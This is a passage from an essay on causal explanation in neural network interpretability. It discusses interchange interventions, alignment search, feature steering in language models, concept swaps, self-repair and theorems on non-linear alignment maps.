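The first weight falls to $1 - 0.5 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.5$. The second stays at −1, because its activation was 0. The same input now gives an output of 0.5, which is closer to the target. In a large network, the training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error and adjusts all the weights accordingly.

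In training, a fact about the network's output changes its weights, but the output comes before the weights it changes. The old weights, the activations and the target determine the new weights by a rule as explicit as the one that computes a neuron's activation. To include training in the causal model, we give each weight a separate variable for every training step, and all the arrows again run forward in time.

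Once training is over, it affects the network only through the weights it left behind. A copy of the network has no training history of its own, but it computes the same activations as the original on any input. The equality network that Geiger and his co-authors built was never trained, and its variable $B_1$ still causes the answer.

A complete list of the weights would let us predict what the model does, but we need its training history to explain how it came to have those weights. Potter and Mitchell borrow the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Turning the key triggers a car's engine to start, and whoever wired the car structured the process so that the key starts the engine and doesn't, for instance, sound the horn. Similarly, a prompt or a steering edit triggers the talk of bridges, and training structured the network so that a high value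 of this feature leads to bridges and not to something else.

A defender can also point out that training doesn't depend on any particular solution. Ellis and Drossel make a similar point about a programmer who can choose among many algorithms to sort a list. If many sets of weights would have reduced the error equally well, the fact that these weights reduce it explains their survival better than their exact values do. This is a good reason to describe training in terms of what the network achieves, but it doesn't make the achievement a cause of changes in the weights in addition to the rule that updates them.

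### Explanation without downward causation

The philosopher John Heil describes what remains of the defenders' case in a 2023 passage quoted in *Mental Causation and Metaphysical Gloss*, where he says that we have "downward causal explanation, but not downward causation". On this view, when we say that Sperry's wheel rolled, we refer to all the interactions of its particles at once. Such an explanation can be better than a list of particles, because the arrangement that matters may be hard to see in the list.

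Some work on language models uses "emergence" for a claim of about this strength. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) would reserve the word for cases in which a network succeeds at a task and has formed new coarse-grained representations that accompany that success. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), quotes a demanding version, in which the coarse-grained variables must explain or predict the behaviour while "screening off" details such as weights and activations. A variable screens off the details if, once we know its value, also knowing the details doesn't improve the prediction.

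A feature can meet this demand for one later neuron and fail it for another. The activations $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 2.5)$ both give the example feature a value of 5. A later neuron with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ has an activation of 5 in both cases, so the feature's value is enough to predict its activation. A neuron with weights $(1, -1)$ has an activation of 0 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the feature's value is not enough. The trained weights determine which kind of neuron a real feature's effects depend on, so we can't find out by analysing the concept of a cause.

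## What experiments on features have shown

In most experiments on features, researchers change a feature and compare the output with that of an unchanged run. If the output differs, the feature can change the network's behaviour, but it may normally play no part in it. Similarly, a fire alarm can empty an office building, but it isn't why people leave every evening.

To show that a feature normally produces some behaviour, an experimenter should start from a run in which the feature is active and the behaviour occurs. The experimenter should then change the feature's value to one it takes on some other input. If the behaviour changes as the high-level model predicts, the feature probably produced the behaviour in the original run.

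### Testing a network against an algorithm

An early test of this kind used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a BERT-based model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences contained several words like "every", "some" and "not". The high-level model was an algorithm from natural logic. It works out how each phrase in one sentence relates to its counterpart in the other, then combines these relations step by step into a verdict.

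If the network follows the algorithm, some group of its activations should represent the relation between, say, the two verb phrases. Copying that group from a run on one pair of sentences into a run on another should then change the verdict as the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Lu and colleagues tried many locations and looked for sets of inputs within which every swap had the predicted result. They found such sets for parts of the algorithm, but no such structure in a simpler network they tested for comparison. The copied activations all came from runs on real inputs, so this is evidence about how the BERT-based model normally works, though only for parts of the algorithm and some of the inputs.

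Trying locations one by one is slow, and it misses variables that the network spreads over shared neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the location instead. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are a layer's activations on the base and source inputs, the patched activations are

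$$h' = h_b + R^{\top} P R\,(h_s - h_b)$$

Here $R$ rotates the coordinates, $P$ keeps the first few rotated coordinates and sets the others to zero, and $R^{\top}$ rotates back. The search adjusts $R$ until the patched network gives the outputs that the high-level model predicts, while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers used this search to find the rotation under which the equality circuit fits a network that had learned the task from examples.

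In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a version of the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it whether a price lay between two bounds. Their high-level model had two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the price was above the lower bound and one for whether it was below the upper bound. They found parts of Alpaca's activation space that matched both variables, and the match held when they changed the inputs and the instructions.

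That check matters because the search picks a rotation for how much it can change the output, so a direction found this way might have no role in ordinary runs.

### Patches that open an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show how this can happen in a network with one input and three hidden units:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

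The output always equals $x$, and all of it comes through $h_3$. The first unit carries $x$, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second unit would affect the output if it ever changed, but it is zero on every input.

Suppose an experimenter patches the direction that combines the first two units equally, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The base input is 1, so the hidden units are at $(1, 0, 1)$ and the output is 1. The source input is 3, so the hidden units are at $(3, 0, 3)$. To give the direction its source value, the experimenter adds 1 to each of the first two units. The units are now at $(2, 1, 1)$, and

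$$y = 2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$$

This output matches the one for the source input, but the match doesn't show that the network uses this direction to store $x$. Patching either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 1. The combined patch works because $h_1$ varies with the input, and moving along the direction turns that variation into a change in $h_2$ that the network never makes on its own.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, on a task where the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction in one layer that, when patched, changed which name the model chose. When they removed the part of the direction that later weights ignore, the effect largely disappeared. If the remaining part had been carrying the information in ordinary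 runs, patching it alone should have worked about as well.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers some explanations that everyone would want to keep. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its alignments.

The reply is right that a direction isn't suspect just because later weights ignore part of it. The direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ could be a genuine feature even if a later neuron reads only the second of the two units. The problem in the toy network is that the patch sets $h_2$ to 1, a value no input produces. The rotated coordinates hide this because the value along the patched direction comes from one real run and the rest of the state comes from another. An experimenter can look for the problem by converting the patched state back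 into the original units and checking whether each unit's value is within its usual range.

### Turning a feature up

Sparse autoencoders reduce this risk because they don't select features for their effect on the output. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its value, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the size of the feature values, so most values are zero on any given token.

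The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the paper in May 2024 and reissued it in May 2026. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, though about 65 per cent of these never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

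The bridge feature is most active on text about the bridge, in several languages, and on pictures of it. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This result shows that the feature can change what the model writes. It is weak evidence about what the feature normally does, because they chose contexts in which the feature was inactive and set it far above any value they had recorded.

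Their experiments on a feature for errors in code come closer. It is active on bugs in three programming languages but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Templeton and colleagues compared normal runs with runs in which they changed this feature or a similar one for addition:

| Code in the prompt | Change to the feature | Normal output | Output after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct function | error feature at 3 times its maximum | (continues normally) | an invented error message |
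| function with a misspelt variable | error feature at −5 times its maximum | an error message | the result the correct code would give |
| function that multiplies 1 by 2 | addition feature at 5 times its maximum | 2 | 3 |

In the second row, the feature would normally be active and the model would report an error. Suppressing the feature stops the report, as expected if the feature helps to produce it. But the autoencoder calculates feature values with a ReLU, so they are never negative in an ordinary run. Setting the feature to −5 times its maximum may push the model towards treating the code as correct, as well as removing the signal that it is wrong. Setting it to zero would have been a better test of what the model does without the feature.

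### The coffee feature

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce these findings outside Anthropic. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and ready-made sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features for each of its 32 layers. Another language model had labelled the features from text that activated them.

Their main example was a feature in layer 18 with the label "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activity rose steadily across four sets of sentences that were more and more closely related to coffee. Steering worked in both directions. With a coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. They also gave it a sentence about part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil. The unsteered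 model continued with "100% Arabica coffee", while a coefficient of −2 produced "100% natural" and some remarks about protein. (These coefficients multiply the feature's vector, so they are not on the same scale as the multiples of the maximum in the Claude experiments.)

More abstract features also worked. At a coefficient of 10, a feature for regret and sadness turned a cheerful sentence about summer into a sorrowful one. At a coefficient of 15, a feature for phrases like "would have" filled a description of photosynthesis with hypothetical statements.

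So Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic result, but they also found that it depended heavily on the layer. Features in the middle of the network gave the best control. Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and steering in late layers tended to have little effect. The strength mattered as well, and the best value differed between features:

| Label of the feature | Layer | Normal completion | Completion with steering |
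|---|---|---|---|
| mentions of coffee | 18 | a margarita | coffee at 2 |
| effects of coffee on health | 15 | a margarita | coffee at 5; hot tea, then coffee, at 6 and 8 |
| mentions of tennis | 16 | baseball | soccer at 1; tennis at 2 |
| pigeons and airborne topics | 18 | hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

At a coefficient of 8, the second feature also began to damage the grammar of the output.

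Some of these surprises may be due to chance, because the model draws its words at random and each completion is a single draw with a fixed random seed. A small shift in the probabilities can turn "baseball" into "soccer" even if the feature mostly raises the probability of "tennis". Comparing the probability of "tennis" with and without steering would show whether the feature does this. The pigeon feature's result is harder to explain by chance, since the answer stayed the same at three strengths and was never a pigeon.

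Some labels also failed to capture how features depended on context. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison". Another feature, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was also active on "exposure" in the photographic sense, and suppressing the feature removed that word from a text about cameras.

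The coffins in the paper's title refer to a feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee", which was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people "lowered the", and the model continued with a coffin. When the feature was steered with a coefficient of −20, the model used words such as "casket" instead. The intervention supports the claim that the feature affects whether the model writes words containing "coff", but it doesn't support the feature's label, since no concept of coffee seems to be involved.

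A label based on the text that activates a feature describes the feature's causes, so it can easily be wrong about its effects. Ronge and colleagues point to some evidence of this in a footnote by Templeton and colleagues, which compares ways to predict how much switching off a feature changes the output. How active the feature was predicted the change much less accurately than an estimate based on the feature's connection to the output.

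The labels also didn't distinguish features from one another. Across the network, Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features whose labels mention coffee, five of them in layer 18. They chose ten terms for each of these five labels, such as "WiFi" for café culture, but the features did not respond most strongly to their own terms. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but behaved differently, both when the model processed text and when they were used for steering.

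Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to warn against generalising from successes, so the examples don't show how often steering fails. They conclude that safety work should prioritise reliably predicting and controlling a model's output over interpreting its internal representations. Their results justify testing each feature's effects separately, whatever its label. But testing outputs alone would not have distinguished the real pathway from the unused one in the three-unit network.

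### Swapping one concept for another

An experimenter can learn more by replacing a feature that the model is already using. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They traced a path from features for Dallas, through features for Texas, to the model's normal answer, "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

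The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the result supports a two-step model in which the answer depends on the state as a separate variable. If the network had gone straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", changing the state should have made no difference. According to *ADAG* (2026), other researchers found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a medical case from the same study of Haiku. Asked which other symptom to check in a pregnant patient with severe pain and nausea, the model normally suggests visual disturbances. When researchers intervened on its features, it suggested decreased appetite, a sign of the illness it had ranked second.

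These are single examples. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports how often such swaps succeed. For every token in a Claude model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues calculated a direction at each layer that tends to make the model say that token, now or later. They averaged the effects of small changes in the activations over a thousand prompts, a method they call the Jacobian lens. They don't claim that it finds every concept, and it works only for concepts that a single token can name.

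To exchange two concepts, researchers measure how strongly a model's activations express each one and swap the two values. They leave the parts of the activations at right angles to both concepts' directions unchanged. In one experiment, they prompted the model for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction was strongly active in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

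Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 factual prompts that each needed one unspoken step. The swap made the predicted answer the model's top output in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The new concept was picked at random from the same category, such as another animal, so luck probably explains few of these successes.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the swap was inserting the answer directly, which would happen if the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8". They made swaps at different depths and found that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the network uses the concept to work out the answer.

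They also built a second representation of each concept, without the lens, by averaging the activations over several prompts that imply it. They split this into the part that a few lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. The lens part made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Across 90 prompts, the swaps gave these results:

| What they swapped | Swaps that gave the predicted answer |
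|---|---|
| the lens directions for the two concepts | 60% |
| the lens part of the second representation | 61% |
| the remainder | 28% |
| the remainder, with the lens values held at normal | 6% |

The last row shows that the remainder has most of its effect by changing the lens values in later layers. If the experimenters prevent that change, little effect remains. Steering alone would show that a direction affects the answer, but not which later variables the effect passes through.

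The lens directions have an advantage over those from distributed alignment search, since nobody optimised them to make these particular swaps succeed. But many swaps failed in another experiment, in which Gurnee and colleagues used the same swap for different questions about the same thing. Exchanging France for China, for example, should change the answers about capital, language and continent. Across four kinds of concept and 16 types of question, 76 of 192 swaps gave the predicted answer, or 101 at double strength. Swaps of countries worked best and swaps of number words did poorly. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly active, which is partly a result of the method, because exchanging two small values changes very little.

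### A feature that is present but not used

Gurnee and colleagues also found cases in which a concept was active but changing it made no difference. They showed Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. The direction for "Spanish" was active whether they asked the model to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. They then exchanged "Spanish" for "French" on the tokens of the question.

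After the swap, the model named the language as French and the author as Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers about the language or its culture in essentially every trial and had little effect on continuing the text or detecting the inserted sentence.

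The swaps show that the direction for "Spanish" causes the model's answers to some questions but not its choice of language when it continues the text. The same direction therefore acts like $B_1$ in the equality circuits when the model answers those questions, and like the idle variable $D_1$ when it continues the text.

A test with line lengths gave a similar result. When asked how many characters a line contained, the model answered 46, and a swap that replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. The same swap changed the model's answer from F to S when it was asked for the first letter of the number. When the model instead continued the text, it broke the line at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the lens and the swap had no effect. The model must have some information about the width to break the line there, so it presumably uses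 activations that the lens doesn't pick up.

The model may still use some feature for Spanish when it continues Spanish text in these cases. The swap changed only one direction, and only on the tokens of the question, so later layers could get the language from the passage itself.

### Parts that take over from one another

A component may contribute to the output even when removing it has no effect. Suppose component $A$ contributes 10 to the output, and a later component $B$ contributes $\mathrm{ReLU}(10 - A)$. Normally $B$ contributes 0, so the output is 10. If an experimenter removes $A$, then $B$ contributes 10 and the output stays the same. The experimenter could reasonably say that the output doesn't depend on $A$, even though $A$ was producing all of it before the removal.

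If we remove $A$ while holding $B$ at its normal value of 0, the output falls to 0. The first experiment measures the total effect of removing $A$, while this one measures only the effect that does not pass through $B$. Both answers are correct. The total effect matters if we want to change the model's behaviour, but we need the second measurement to explain an ordinary run.

Language models do compensate in this way. In the sentence about Mary and John, certain attention heads (parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens) copy the name "Mary" to the end. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, disabled these heads in GPT-2 Small. Other heads then copied the name instead, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 per cent. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one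 attention layer from a model with 7 billion parameters, a later one compensated for part of the loss. Training methods that switch off parts of a network at random would encourage such backups, but this model was trained without them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced some of the compensation to normalisation, which rescales the whole list of activations and needs no backup. For example, dividing $(3, 4)$ by its length of 5 gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. Removing the second entry reduces the length to 3, so the first entry becomes 1 instead of 0.6. Whatever remains therefore has more influence than before.

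### Changing several neurons together

If either of two neurons is enough to activate a third, as in Baumgartner's example, the third stays active until an experimenter removes both. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) proposes a way to map such joint effects and tests it on very small networks that sort points in a plane into four quadrants, not on language models.

To suppress a group of neurons, he gradually changes the network's input until they are all at zero, then checks whether some other neuron has changed by more than a set margin. In a network he designed by hand, with one first-layer neuron for each side of each axis, this method found ten links between single neurons and four links from a pair of neurons to a third in each quadrant. The maps of trained networks were much larger, with up to 365 neurons and links in total, compared with at most 23 for the hand-designed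 networks. Some of the links in the trained networks ran from four neurons to a fifth. But untrained networks, with random weights, gave maps of similar size. For one of the two designs, five of the twelve maps from untrained networks were larger than the trained network's map for the same quadrant. The number of links is therefore not evidence that training created them.

Bleher points out that his test checks only whether suppressing the group has an effect, without comparing this with the effect of suppressing each neuron alone. The test could therefore show a link from two neurons to a third even if one of the two produced the whole effect. It can also miss real joint effects, because it is applied to a pair only if it has already found a link between the two neurons.

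Changing the input keeps the network in states that some input can produce, so it avoids the problem in the three-unit network. But it is not an intervention on the neurons in Woodward's sense, because the new input can affect the other neuron by a route that bypasses the group. The strongest links in the hand-designed network run in both directions between first-layer neurons and a neuron in the next layer. A later neuron can't affect an earlier one during a single pass, so the backward links must come from the input change, which affects both. Setting the group's activations directly would rule out these links, but it could again put the network into a state that no input produces.

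## When a causal abstraction proves too little

Calling a feature a cause because it belongs to a high-level model that fits the network is informative only if other high-level models would not have fitted. Whether they fit depends on which alignment maps we allow. A rotation is a modest change of coordinates, but if researchers may use any reversible function, almost every algorithm fits almost every network, and a perfect fit is no longer evidence about what the network does.

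### Recoding an idle variable

The equality circuit with the idle variable is small enough to show how this happens. In that circuit, $D_1$ records whether the first pair is equal, and the output copies $D_2$, the final answer. Matching $B_1$ with $D_1$ gave an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only 50 per cent. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the same two values in new coordinates:

$$b_1 = D_1, \qquad b_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$$

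The recoding loses no information, because $D_2 = [b_1 = b_2]$ recovers the old value. The new $b_2$ is 1 exactly when the second pair is equal, so the recoded circuit seems to contain both $B_1$ and $B_2$.

On the base input $(1,1,0,1)$, $D_1$ is 1 and $D_2$ is 0, so $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$. On the source input $(1,0,0,0)$, $b_1 = 0$. Patching this value into the base run makes both coordinates 0. To run the rest of the circuit, the experimenter has to convert them back, which gives $D_1 = 0$ and $D_2 = [0 = 0] = 1$. The output copies the 1, as the original equality circuit predicts. The output matches the prediction for every base and source, so the IIA rises from 50 to 100 per cent.

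But the edit to $b_1$ worked by overwriting $D_2$, which holds the answer. In the patched run, the conversion formula performed a step that the circuit lacks, comparing $b_1$ with $b_2$ and putting the result where the output would copy it.

### From rocks to neural networks

Philosophers of computation have argued about a similar problem for decades. In 1988, Hilary Putnam attacked the idea that a physical system runs a program whenever its states can be mapped to the program's states. Suppose a rock warms from 10 to 11 to 12 degrees while a program goes through states $A$, $B$ and $A$. If we map 10 and 12 degrees to $A$ and 11 degrees to $B$, the rock runs the program by that standard. Under a different mapping, the rock would run a different program.

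David Chalmers replied that a mapping like this has to meet too few requirements. On his account, a computational state has several components. A separate part of the physical system must realise each component, and these parts must affect one another as the program requires. The rock fails because its temperature is a single quantity and the mapping does not cover what the rock would have done in other states. Causal abstraction has similar requirements, since it matches parts with variables and tests what happens under interventions.

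Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that these demands are still not enough. Their theorem covers interventions with values that some input produces, including values from runs that someone has already patched. It holds for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
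- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is less strict than it sounds. Sutter and colleagues prove that it holds with probability 1 for transformers, the usual design for language models, if their weights are random and their activations are exact real numbers.

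The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time. Because different inputs produce different activations at each layer, a layer's state identifies the input. The map can therefore give each state new coordinates so that every coordinate has a different value for every state. Each coordinate then identifies the input by itself, so a lookup table can convert it into the value of any high-level variable we assign to it.

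An interchange intervention mixes coordinates from different runs, which may produce a combination that no ordinary run has. The map must convert this combination back into activations, and we are still free to choose which ones. We can choose activations that make the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. There are uncountably many of them and only countably many combinations, so each combination can have its own. We chose the value of $D_2$ in the recoded equality circuit in the same way.

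### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation. They tested this on small networks for hierarchical equality and on Pythia, a family of open language models available at many sizes and stages of training. The Pythia models had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm for this task uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name.

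| Network | Solves the task? | Proposed algorithm | IIA with a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| equality network, trained | yes, over 99% | compare each pair, then compare the results | nearly perfect in every layer |
| equality network, untrained | no | the same | over 80% |
| Pythia, four sizes, untrained | no | find the giver, output the other name | 100% |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters, trained | yes | the same | nearly perfect |
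| equality network, trained | yes, over 99% | copy the first object, then compute the answer | about 50% |

The two smallest Pythia models never learned the task, even after full training. The algorithm could still be fitted to them, though less well than before training.

An untrained network has random weights, which scramble the information in a sentence without destroying it. The search trains the map on many examples with the algorithm's answer as the target. The map can learn to extract who is giving from the scrambled activations and produce activations that make the random later layers output the right name. A high score may therefore show only that the map has learned the task.

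The score of 100 per cent also leaves out the case where a run is patched with its own activations. Such a patch changes nothing, whatever the map, so an untrained model would still give its usual wrong answers. The formal definition of abstraction includes this case, which is why the theorem has to assume that the network solves the task. By that definition, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the untrained models, even though they get perfect IIA on the usual test.

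The last row of the table is an exception. Further experiments suggested that the activations did contain the first object, but that the reversible network was too small to use it. Geiger, Harding and Icard take the difficulty of learning such maps as a sign of how contorted the maps are. This seems right for the algorithm in the last row, but the search found maps for the others without much trouble.

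### Counting the explanations of a small network

Flexible maps are only part of the problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many competing explanations without recoding any activations. Their networks were small enough to search the candidates systematically. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

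In one search, they started from the network. They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination, and found 85 remaining parts, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. Then they tried to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. A neuron that adds two inputs, for example, can have the value 0, 1 or 2. If 1 and 2 both count as "on", it is an OR gate, and if only 2 does, it is an AND gate. Whenever several labels were consistent with the labels of the earlier neurons, they followed up each one. They found an average of 535.8 consistent labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. (An overview diagram in the paper gives only 25 distinct ones, so the total probably depends on what counts as a different labelling.)

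In the other search, they started from two algorithms for XOR:

$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B)$$

$$(A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

They tried every way of matching the steps of each algorithm with groups of neurons, and tested each match with interchange interventions. They found 159 matches with an IIA of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm.

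As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

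The circuit counts make the disagreement look larger than it is. Suppose a network computes XOR twice, in two separate halves, and averages the results. Each half is a perfect circuit when it runs alone, but the network's normal answer comes from both. Many of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a connection that has little effect. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because interchange interventions leave the rest of the network running.

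Méloux and colleagues conclude that the standard tests don't guarantee a unique explanation, but they leave open whether this matters. Several explanations may be equally good for someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but finding out which algorithm it runs requires stricter tests.

### Limits on the map

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the idle circuit, this excludes the misleading recoding. With a base run of $(D_1, D_2) = (1,0)$ and a source run of $(0,0)$, setting $B_1$ to its source value should change the answer from no to yes, so the patch has to raise $D_2$ from 0 to 1. With a base of $(1,1)$ and a source of $(0,1)$, it has to lower $D_2$ from 1 to 0. The change a linear patch makes depends only on the difference between source and base, which is $(-1,0)$ in both cases. It therefore changes $D_2$ by the same amount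 both times and can't succeed in both.

Linear maps also did better than flexible ones at distinguishing trained from untrained language models. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's progress on the task and came close to 100 per cent only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues admit that this inclines them to favour linear maps, but they can't justify the preference formally. The linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn some of the task by itself.

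Restricting the maps to linear ones would be a mistake for a network that stores information non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues found this in 2024 in small recurrent networks (which read a sequence one symbol at a time) trained to repeat what they had read. The direction of a pattern encoded the symbol, and its size encoded the position. When a symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay along the same line, so no rotation could separate them. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no similar case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Linear maps are therefore a sensible default for these models, but they depend on an empirical assumption that could be false. They also can't be the whole solution, because Méloux and colleagues found their competing explanations among ordinary groups of neurons.

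If we instead prefer the simplest algorithm, our choice between the two XOR formulas depends on whether we count "not" as a gate. Without counting it, both formulas have three gates. If each "not" counts, the first has four and the second has five. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

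The simplicity of the map is more informative. A non-linear map with eight layers fitted the 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers fitted it perfectly only later in training. So training changed the model in a way that the most powerful map concealed. However, nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity a better fit is worth. Researchers disputed the same question about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations, and never settled it. At a minimum, researchers can fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and publish both scores.

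Another option is to require each rule of the algorithm to have its own counterpart in the network, as in Lorenz and Tull's mechanism-level abstraction. The misleading account of the idle circuit fails this test in the circuit's own variables, because $b_2$ depends on both $D_1$ and $D_2$, so the rule for $B_2$ has no separate counterpart. But after the recoding, the circuit has the same rules as the original equality circuit, and the test excludes nothing. The requirement therefore helps only if we have already settled which coordinates to use. The labelled XOR circuits also passed a test of this kind, which required each neuron's label to follow from the labels of the neurons feeding into it.

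### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept that a network implements an algorithm under any reversible map, however strange, because the map would in principle give an experimenter full control over the algorithm's variables. But they don't think every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. Researchers usually see only a sample of a network's behaviour and want to know what it will do with other inputs, or after more training.

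For example, suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child does the task by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the two results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. If the child fails, the original explanation was too general, and whatever we took to represent "same" represented at most "same shape" or "same face".

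This standard also counts against the recoded idle circuit. Suppose someone repairs a fault in the rule for comparing the first pair. In the original equality circuit, the answers improve because $C$ depends on $B_1$. In the idle circuit, repairing the rule for $D_1$ changes no answers because $D_2$ compares the pairs separately. Someone who relied on the recoded description would have predicted an improvement.

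There is some evidence that the standard works for language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study in which Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate causal variables, and could then predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task that might defeat other methods. A variant of the price question, for instance, might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Sutter and colleagues found that a non-linear map for the sentences about giving did badly when the test used names absent from its training data, though their maps worked on new inputs of the same kind as the training data. Whether a map passes therefore depends on how different the new cases are. If it fails, researchers also have to check whether the network itself can handle those cases, since the map may not be the cause of the failure.

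The standard cannot always single out one explanation. XOR on two binary inputs has only four cases, and both formulas get all of them right, so there is nothing new to predict. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this. They find it hard to imagine what more one could ask of an explanation of a single, fully specified behaviour than the control an abstraction provides.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask for more. They want explanations to be model-level (about the network itself), ontic (about real structure in it), causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Falsifiability matters most here because, if any map is allowed and the theorem's assumptions hold, no interchange intervention can refute the claim that a network implements a given algorithm. The claim becomes falsifiable again once researchers say in advance which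 maps they will accept.

A further criterion, "explanatory faithfulness", requires the intermediate states in an explanation to match the network's activations closely at each layer. This rules out an explanation that only gets the outputs right. But an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables can match thousands of activations only through an alignment map, so we again have to decide which maps to allow.

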